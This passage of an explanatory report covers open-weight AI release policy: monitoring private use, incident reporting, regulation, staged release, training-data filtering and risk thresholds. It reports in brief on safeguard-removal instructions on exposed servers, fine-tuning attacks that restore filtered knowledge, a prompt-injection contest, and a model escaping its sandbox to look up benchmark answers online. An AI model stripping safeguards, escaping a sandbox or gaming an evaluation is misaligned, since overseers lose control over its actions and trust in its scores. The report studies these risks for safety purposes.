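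### Copies on private machines

An open-weight model can run on a computer with no internet connection, and the only record of what someone asked it may be on that person's own disk. Outside observers therefore can't count private uses.

Some private copies are visible by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or at work, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, where scanners can find it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a security study done with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half the servers advertised the ability to use tools, for instance to run code. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards,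 and there may be more because the scan saw only the instructions that servers disclosed.

The scan could show which models people had installed, but not what they asked the models. It also missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, which probably includes people hiding a crime. The number of exposed servers is therefore a lower bound on the number of privately run servers.

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, put four decoy Ollama servers on the internet, two in a commercial data centre and two at a university. In 84 days, the servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the server's software or models. Another 56,063 were prompts for a model to do something, usually a trivial task such as multiplying 7 by 8, probably to check that it worked. Only 19 of the prompts were toxic,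 including one for a methamphetamine recipe.

The figure of 19 in 56,063 does not measure how often people use open-weight models for harm. The decoys had no model behind them and gave canned answers, or at best did simple sums, so anyone with a serious request would soon have left. People with their own model had no reason to visit.

The decoys are better evidence of what criminals do to exposed servers. Visitors tried to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and plant a message demanding bitcoin. They also sent 501 requests to download models with their refusals removed. This fits a danger SentinelLABS describes, in which criminals use a stranger's computer to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Testing what a model knows would not have revealed this danger.

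### Incidents without a rate

Developers of closed models sometimes publish accounts of the abuse they have caught, including spam, phishing, disinformation and attacks on computer networks. Tse and colleagues suggest using these accounts to infer how people misuse open-weight models. If criminals use a closed model for a certain kind of fraud, evaluators have good reason to test open-weight models of similar ability for it.

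The amount of abuse is harder to infer. When a company bans a group of fraudsters from its closed model, they may switch to an open-weight one, so abuse of closed models could fall while abuse of open-weight models rises.

Incident databases cover both open-weight and closed models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used three workshops and a review of research to examine the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. It reports that each database has its own inclusion criteria. One workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". A database is likely to include a single strange or shocking case but may miss a thousand small frauds. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

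Even a perfect list of incidents would not tell evaluators how dangerous a model is per use. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × chance of harm per use × chance that somebody reports the harm

Evaluators can't calculate how often an open-weight model causes harm by counting reports, because nobody knows how many times people have used the model. The share of harms that people report is usually unknown too. Suppose a database contains 100 reports about a model, and people report 10% of harms. The model has then caused about 1,000 harms, which is one per 1,000 uses if people used it a million times, but one per million uses if they used it a billion times.

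Trends can mislead for the same reason. Total downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. If use grew at the same pace while reported incidents tripled, reported incidents per use would have halved. The raw count would still matter to the police, who would have three times as many cases to investigate, but it can't show whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one.

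### How regulators find the side effects of medicines

Even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare side effect, as the rule of three shows. After approving a drug, regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how this works. In trials before its US approval in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 infants who got the vaccine developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who did not get it. The difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, 12 of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

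The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could compare the number of reported cases with the number expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and the weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 years of infant life. Before the vaccine, about 51 infants in 100,000 went to hospital with the condition each year, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases within a week of a dose. The reports included 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, but doctors report only a fraction of the cases they see, so the true number was probably well above 15. The CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000 infants.

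Regulators can look for warning signs even without knowing how many people took a drug. Suppose 3% of reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 0.5% of reports about all other drugs. Liver damage is then six times as common in reports about the new drug. This does not prove that the drug is to blame, since publicity can also produce a surge of reports, but it gives investigators a reason to study the drug further. AI researchers could make the same comparison between models if incident reports named the model involved.

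Monitoring after release often can't link a harm to a particular AI model. A doctor knows which vaccine an infant received, but the victim of a phishing email, unlike the criminal who sent it, doesn't know whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one.

In medicine, doctors are also well placed to report harm. They see the patient before and after treatment, can recognise an unusual illness and have a professional reason to tell the regulator. A hospital that runs an open-weight model could similarly report unsafe advice from the model. This kind of reporting could therefore work for accidents among legitimate users, but it is much less suited to deliberate misuse.

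Finally, RotaShield did no further damage once the manufacturer stopped supplying it and doctors stopped giving it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could produce some of the missing reports. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test how well they resist attacks, and report serious incidents.

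The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, sets deadlines for a developer's first report of a serious incident. The shortest is two days after the developer learns of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and the longest is 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines are the same whether or not the developer publishes its model's weights.

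But developers can report only the incidents they know about. Under the code, they should look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to contact them. An open-weight developer with no usage records must therefore rely largely on the same news coverage as the databases to meet its legal duty. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by requiring a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, this could stop official distribution but would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

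California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no exemption for open weights either. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of these models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

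Under SB 53, harm from misuse generally counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexual deepfakes and ordinary fraud would not qualify, nor would a small harm of a new kind, which might give evaluators their earliest warning.

### Testing old models with new methods

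An outsider's new technique can change a model's risk as much as anything its developer does. Published weights don't change, so evaluators can test them again whenever somebody invents a better way to train or use them. The reasoning method that Muennighoff and colleagues applied to Qwen2.5 in early 2025 was a good occasion to repeat the tests from the previous September.

Testing every derivative this way would be expensive. Running a simple fine-tuning attack once on each of the 8,608 models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* would cost about $430,000, at $50 per attack. Covering all 3 million models on Hugging Face would cost $150 million, and testing them against the next technique would cost that much again. A thorough test like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, at about $1 million per model, would cost $8.6 billion for the 8,608 models alone.

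Evaluators can test a random sample of 300 of the 8,608 derivatives for about $15,000 and estimate the share that gives dangerous help to within about 6 percentage points. But the sample has only about a 3.5% chance of including the most dangerous derivative. Evaluators can improve on this by testing the most downloaded derivatives first.

They can also concentrate on the parent models, because people build most derivatives from a few model families. Qwen alone accounted for 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026. If a new method makes a parent model dangerous, it will probably work on many of its derivatives too. Ten different $50 attacks on each of the 1,500 leading models would cost $750,000, although attacks on the largest models would cost more than $50 each.

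This would still miss dangers that the derivatives acquired later, and those dangers may have little to do with a derivative's purpose. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Testing such a model only on computer security would not reveal the malicious advice.

Outside researchers can share the work, and the larger number of users after release helps. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that invited the public to attack AI models with prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Participants found more than 60,000 that worked. A few dozen evaluators would struggle to find that many, and the results can go into the tests for later models.

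Researchers who do this work can face legal risks. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently promise not to take legal action against people who test safeguards in good faith, and that some impose terms that hinder such tests. Publishing a finding can also help criminals, and the developer cannot fix every copy before publication, as a browser maker can. It may make more sense to warn those the discovery endangers before telling the public.

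### Acting on a discovery

Hosts and repositories can remove a harmful derivative. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face took down models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, citing the licence of the project they came from. Earlier removal prevents more downloads. Suppose a derivative's monthly downloads halve every month, so that half of the total come in the first month. Removing it after one month then prevents at most half of all downloads, and after three months at most an eighth. Determined users may still find a copy elsewhere.

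Servers are harder to deal with. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but SentinelLABS points out that there may be nobody with the authority to do this on a home network. Its researchers could not determine the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the classification method, so even finding the right person to contact could be hard.

Warnings can help even if nobody finds the copies of a model. A bank can tell customers about a new kind of fraud, and a repository can tell a woman that somebody has published a model trained to imitate her face. Warning the people who run a flawed model is harder, because the developer has no list of them. A notice on the download page reaches only those who return to it.

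**Repairing the target** can protect people even from users who ignore every warning. After Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks, Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. This would work against every copy of GLM-5.3 and against other models that use the same method. Tse and colleagues give the biological example of companies that make DNA to order checking each sequence for dangerous material. But loneliness and damaged reputations have no equivalent repair, and even a good repair can take years to reach everyone.

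Discovering a harm also helps the evaluators of later models, who no longer have to imagine it. For example, there had been two years of deepfake uploads before Flux came out. But the information has to arrive quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within about four months of each other, so if monitoring takes a year to identify a harm, a developer working at that pace may already have released two or three more models.

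## How should a release decision allow for harms nobody has foreseen?

Monitoring may reveal an unforeseen harm after release, but by then the developer cannot take the weights back. Developers who want to allow for such harms therefore have to do so before release.

### Marks's protocol

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Marks borrowed a plan from how cryptographers handle security flaws. A researcher who breaks a widely used scheme first warns the people who depend on it, gives them time to fix it, and only then publishes the attack. For example, when Google broke SHA-1, a method of computing short fingerprints of files, it announced the result without enough detail for others to copy it at once and gave people 90 days to stop using SHA-1.

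Marks's version for AI models has four steps:

1. Evaluators look for significant novel harms that the model could cause. They have at least the tools that users will have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed model.
2. They disclose the dangers they find. Marks left open whether they should tell the government, an outside monitor or the people at risk.
3. The developer works with others until society can withstand everyone having the model. For example, somebody might publish a tool that reliably detects the model's phishing emails, or the government might close DNA-synthesis companies that don't screen their orders.
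4. Once somebody certifies that these defences are in place, the developer may publish the weights.

Marks gave two extreme cases. Llama 2 probably enabled no significant novel harms, so Meta could have published it as soon as the evaluators finished. A model that could tell anyone how to turn rocks and air into a black hole would stay closed for good, because no defence is plausible. Between these extremes, the developer has to wait until the defences are ready, even if that takes ten years, whereas a cryptographer can set a deadline.

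The third step prepares society only for dangers that evaluators found in the first step. Marks called this the part of the protocol that made him most nervous. Some preparations would also help against dangers that evaluators missed. For example, a company that screens every DNA order may stop a pathogen that no evaluator had in mind, but society can't build a defence against a kind of harm that nobody has described.

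### Would anyone finish the preparations?

Marks himself thought the protocol might amount to a ban. He guessed that within a few years the best models could be able to cause major catastrophes if published, and that nobody would be able to fix the weaknesses in time, even with AI's help. He replied that people who expect slower progress should like the protocol too, because if they are right, evaluators will find little and developers will be free to publish.

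That reply works only if evaluators can finish the first step, and they cannot finish it if they must rule out every novel harm. A lower standard of proof would let some unforeseen harms through.

A commenter on the post raised the more practical problem that many small groups publish modified models, and few of them could afford a thorough evaluation. One reply was to apply the protocol only to foundation models (the large models that others build on), such as those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

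The same commenter doubted that anyone would have an incentive to finish the preparations. In cryptography, the deadline puts pressure on whoever has to fix the flaw. Under Marks's protocol, a company could put off its repairs indefinitely and the model would stay closed. Marks saw this problem and suggested that the government fine companies that delay. Another commenter had the opposite worry, that a developer might promise a biodefence plan within four years and then push to publish at the end of that time, whether or not the plan has worked.

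Some harms are also much easier to cause than to prevent. One commenter gave the example of a chatbot that people fall in love with, which is probably easier to build than a technology that prevents this. Defence can also be the easier side, since an AI model that reliably finds flaws in software might be able to rewrite the software without them. But a single severe harm with no good defence would be enough to keep a model closed, as Marks accepted in the black-hole case. This position is consistent, but it makes a ban more likely as models gain a wider range of capabilities.

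Even disclosure can be risky. Marks noted that biologists are more reluctant than computer scientists to discuss weaknesses openly, partly because biological weaknesses are so hard to fix. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told nobody about the idea of a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population, until he was sure it would help defenders more than attackers. Evaluators who found a new way to cause a pandemic might have to keep most of the details from the people they wanted to warn.

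In 2024, someone who had taken up Marks's idea suggested fixing the length of the waiting period so that red tape and special interests could not prolong it. The rule would apply only if open-weight models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. During the wait, people could build the new model into their defences, perhaps by using it through the developer's interface.

A fixed period restores the deadline, so companies that delay their repairs do so at their own risk. It also applies whether or not the evaluators have found anything, which makes it better suited to unforeseen harms than the original protocol. However, the weights come out at the end of the period even if the defences aren't ready. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the period in advance and extend it only if somebody finds a specific, severe danger.

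### Letting people use the model first

A waiting period reveals little about unforeseen harms if nobody uses the model in the meantime. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines suggests stages such as monitored access through an interface, fine-tuning on the developer's own machines, and early access for vetted defenders. The developer can withdraw any of these. OpenAI could not do so in its staged release of GPT-2, because each stage after the announcement made another set of weights permanently public.

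People who use a model through a hosted service before its weights are released can find harms that evaluators missed, because they don't work from the evaluators' list of harms. Suppose a model has a harmful use that nobody has thought of, and each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it on any given day. If 100,000 people use the model for two weeks, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them will find it. If the developer notices half of such cases, it has about a 50% chance of learning of the harm before it releases the weights. After 90 days of hosted use, the developer's chance of learning of it would be about 99%.

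If a stage were limited to 1,000 vetted testers, they would have only a 1.4% chance of finding the same use in two weeks, even if they reported everything. To match the larger group, they would need to be 50 times as productive as ordinary users. But the larger group is more likely to include people who would use what they found to do harm, a tension Thinking Machines acknowledges.

Z.AI, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI gave the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws as the reason, and that it had trained the model specifically to find them by letting it practise in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for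 delaying a release.

Z.AI combined the delay with help for defenders. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. This resembles the second and third steps of Marks's protocol. But two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws, given that Google allowed people 90 days to abandon a single method.

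Delaying a release also restricts only the model being held back. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.AI attributes the improvement to later training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a well-resourced team might have been able to train that model to a similar level without waiting for Z.AI.

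Moonshot's next release had an even shorter hosted stage. The company made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and interface in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days after the launch (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*).

### What early access cannot reveal

During a hosted stage, the developer can keep records of what people do with the model, so somebody planning a crime has a good reason to wait two weeks for a private copy. A hosted stage without incidents is therefore much better evidence about accidents and careless use than about deliberate misuse.

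Hosted users also can't merge the model with other models or edit its internal activity, and they normally use it with its safeguards on. Fine-tuning on the developer's machines would reveal some of what people want to train the model to do, but people with something to hide would again prefer to wait.

Other problems take longer to appear than a short stage allows. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could take even longer to develop.

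Even a long hosted stage cannot show what people will do with tools that don't exist yet, such as the later model that supplied the examples used to improve Qwen2.5's maths.

### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers can also allow for unforeseen harms by limiting what a model learns. If a model has never learned how to modify viruses, it lacks the knowledge for any misuse that involves modifying them, including misuses nobody has imagined. The developer has to choose which subjects to exclude but does not need to list the ways people might misuse them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

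O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the main experiment on this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data without most of the documents relevant to biological threats. To find these documents, they listed technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

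The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on questions about potentially dangerous biology when they could not compare the possible answers. They did not do noticeably worse on tests of other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

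But the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them summaries of papers containing the answers. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may understand the paper much better than that person does.

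Ten thousand steps is also not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle, since the biology papers they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. That expense might stop a hobbyist, but not the well-funded adversary in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

The models were small and weak by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of danger. Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes found that the resulting models were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, it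 would do little about a chatbot that flatters vulnerable people.

### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

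The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

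The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor. The new training added about 48 points to Kimi K3's score, compared with the roughly 57 it would have added without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only a sixth of the increase.

Two differences from the biology experiment probably explain the modest result. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever security knowledge Kimi K3 had. Writing an exploit also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas a model that writes software can do without most of virology. It would be useful to know how much security training an outsider would need to regain the missing 9.5 points. If very little is enough, the removal will mainly affect people who use the model without further training.

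### Added risk or absolute risk?

After the tests and removals, a developer still has to decide how much danger to accept. It can compare the model with what people already have (the added-risk standard) or with a fixed level of danger (the absolute standard). OpenAI used both for gpt-oss when it compared the retrained model with rival open-weight models and with the "High" level in its policy.

OpenAI also applied an absolute standard to a closed model in August 2026. The company said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so its policy required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could not rely on safeguards, because users can remove them. It would have to make the model less capable, wait for society's defences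 to improve, or keep the weights private.

Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines assessed it mainly by how much risk it added compared with existing open-weight models. Its tests included harmful prompts in 17 languages that used text, images or sound, and similar-looking harmless prompts to check whether the model refused too much. The company considered the comparison with existing models important but "not sufficient", and also examined whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility could make existing dangers easier to exploit.

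Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the baseline matters. It is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but on Moonshot's test it is no better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which is also an open-weight model. Without the removal, it would have beaten DeepSeek's model. Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that closed models at least three months old were still ahead.

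The total risk can grow quickly if every developer reasons this way. Suppose that with today's models, a novice has a 1% chance of completing a certain attack, and evaluators approve any new model that raises this chance by no more than a fifth over the best model already public. If each release stays within that limit, they all pass, but the increases compound.

| Number of releases | Novice's chance of success |
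|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 2.1% |
| 8 | 4.3% |
| 12 | 8.9% |
| 16 | 18.5% |

If six developers each published two such models a year, the chance would rise almost ninefold in one year without any of them breaking the rule. An absolute limit of 2% would have allowed the first three releases and blocked the fourth. Developers could also keep the added-risk standard but compare each model with those available on a fixed date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend means they should change the threshold.

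An absolute limit works poorly unless most developers observe it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Once somebody has published a model above the limit, a second developer who holds back a similar one prevents little harm and gives up the benefits. Özcan and colleagues want common standards under which a developer opens a model only as far as it can demonstrate safety.

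The right limit can also change over time. Tse and colleagues argue that a model too dangerous for one society may be acceptable for another with better defences against hacking, disinformation and biological threats. A developer could therefore be right to hold back a model this year and publish it next year if defences have improved.

Neither standard measures unforeseen harms directly, but comparison with older models can provide indirect evidence about them. If a new model is no more capable than one that has been public for a year, a common harm that both make possible has probably begun to appear, even if no evaluator thought of it, because many people have already explored the older model. This reasoning is weaker for rare or hidden harms, and it fails if the new model has a feature the old one lacked, which is why Thinking Machines was right to look at images and sound separately.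 No such record exists for a model far more capable than any the public has used. A release decision should therefore allow more for unforeseen harms the further the new model goes beyond older ones.

### What does waiting cost?

A model that stays closed does not help the researchers, hospitals and speakers of minority languages who need open weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about a model more thoroughly when its weights are open, as Tse and colleagues point out.

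Open weights also benefit safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. A commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* reported skimming, with a colleague, the summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2. They judged that about seven helped safety more than capabilities, five helped capabilities more, and eight favoured neither. The sample is small and informal, but it doesn't support the idea that open weights mainly speed up the development of more capable models.

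Defenders can use open-weight models to look for flaws in their own systems without a closed developer's permission. Moonshot makes this argument for teams that maintain old software, which rarely gets a security review. The 2,436 flaws in Z.AI's ledger suggest that defenders have many to find. Delaying a release can therefore leave some systems exposed for longer. But defenders can do part of this work with closed models in the months before open-weight models catch up, a period AISI called a "short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

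The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found little research on open-weight AI itself. Most open-source software cannot help anyone make a weapon, so its record may not apply to open-weight AI.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against restricting open weights in advance, because they are the only way for people to truly own an AI model and because a campaign to ban them would use up much political goodwill and fail. In its view, governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with an open-weight model, but a ban would follow long before society collapsed. The paper also argues that AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective,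 so a small attack would probably give warning of larger ones.

The post concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not happen in time to serve as a warning. And after the first disaster, a government could stop the next release but could not retrieve the model responsible or any published before it. Waiting for the first harm is therefore more reasonable for hacking, where defenders can repair the damaged systems, than for a pandemic.

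Some advocates of openness also take hacking more seriously than earlier threats. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* describes the risk to computer systems as much more tangible than the biological risks people feared from GPT-4. But it points out that an attacker also needs good scaffolding and enough computing power, so publishing the weights of a very large model does not immediately give everyone its full abilities.

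*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also argues that open weights could reduce the even larger risk of an AI takeover by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Both effects are very uncertain, and a developer who considered only one of them could easily make the wrong decision.

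A simple calculation can help decide how long to wait. Suppose that publishing a model would bring $50 million of benefits a month beyond those of hosted access. There is a 2% chance that it would also cause an unforeseen harm costing $10 billion, and a month of hosted use has a 30% chance of revealing that harm if it exists. The first month of waiting then prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × 0.3 × $10 billion = $60 million

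which is more than the month costs. If a second month would raise the chance of discovery by only another 10 percentage points, it would prevent a loss of about $20 million, and the developer should publish instead of waiting. But if the possible harm were $100 billion, the second month would be worth about $200 million, four times its cost. If hosted use has no chance of revealing a harm, because it depends on private misuse or on next year's technology, waiting for more evidence of this kind is worth nothing, however severe the harm.
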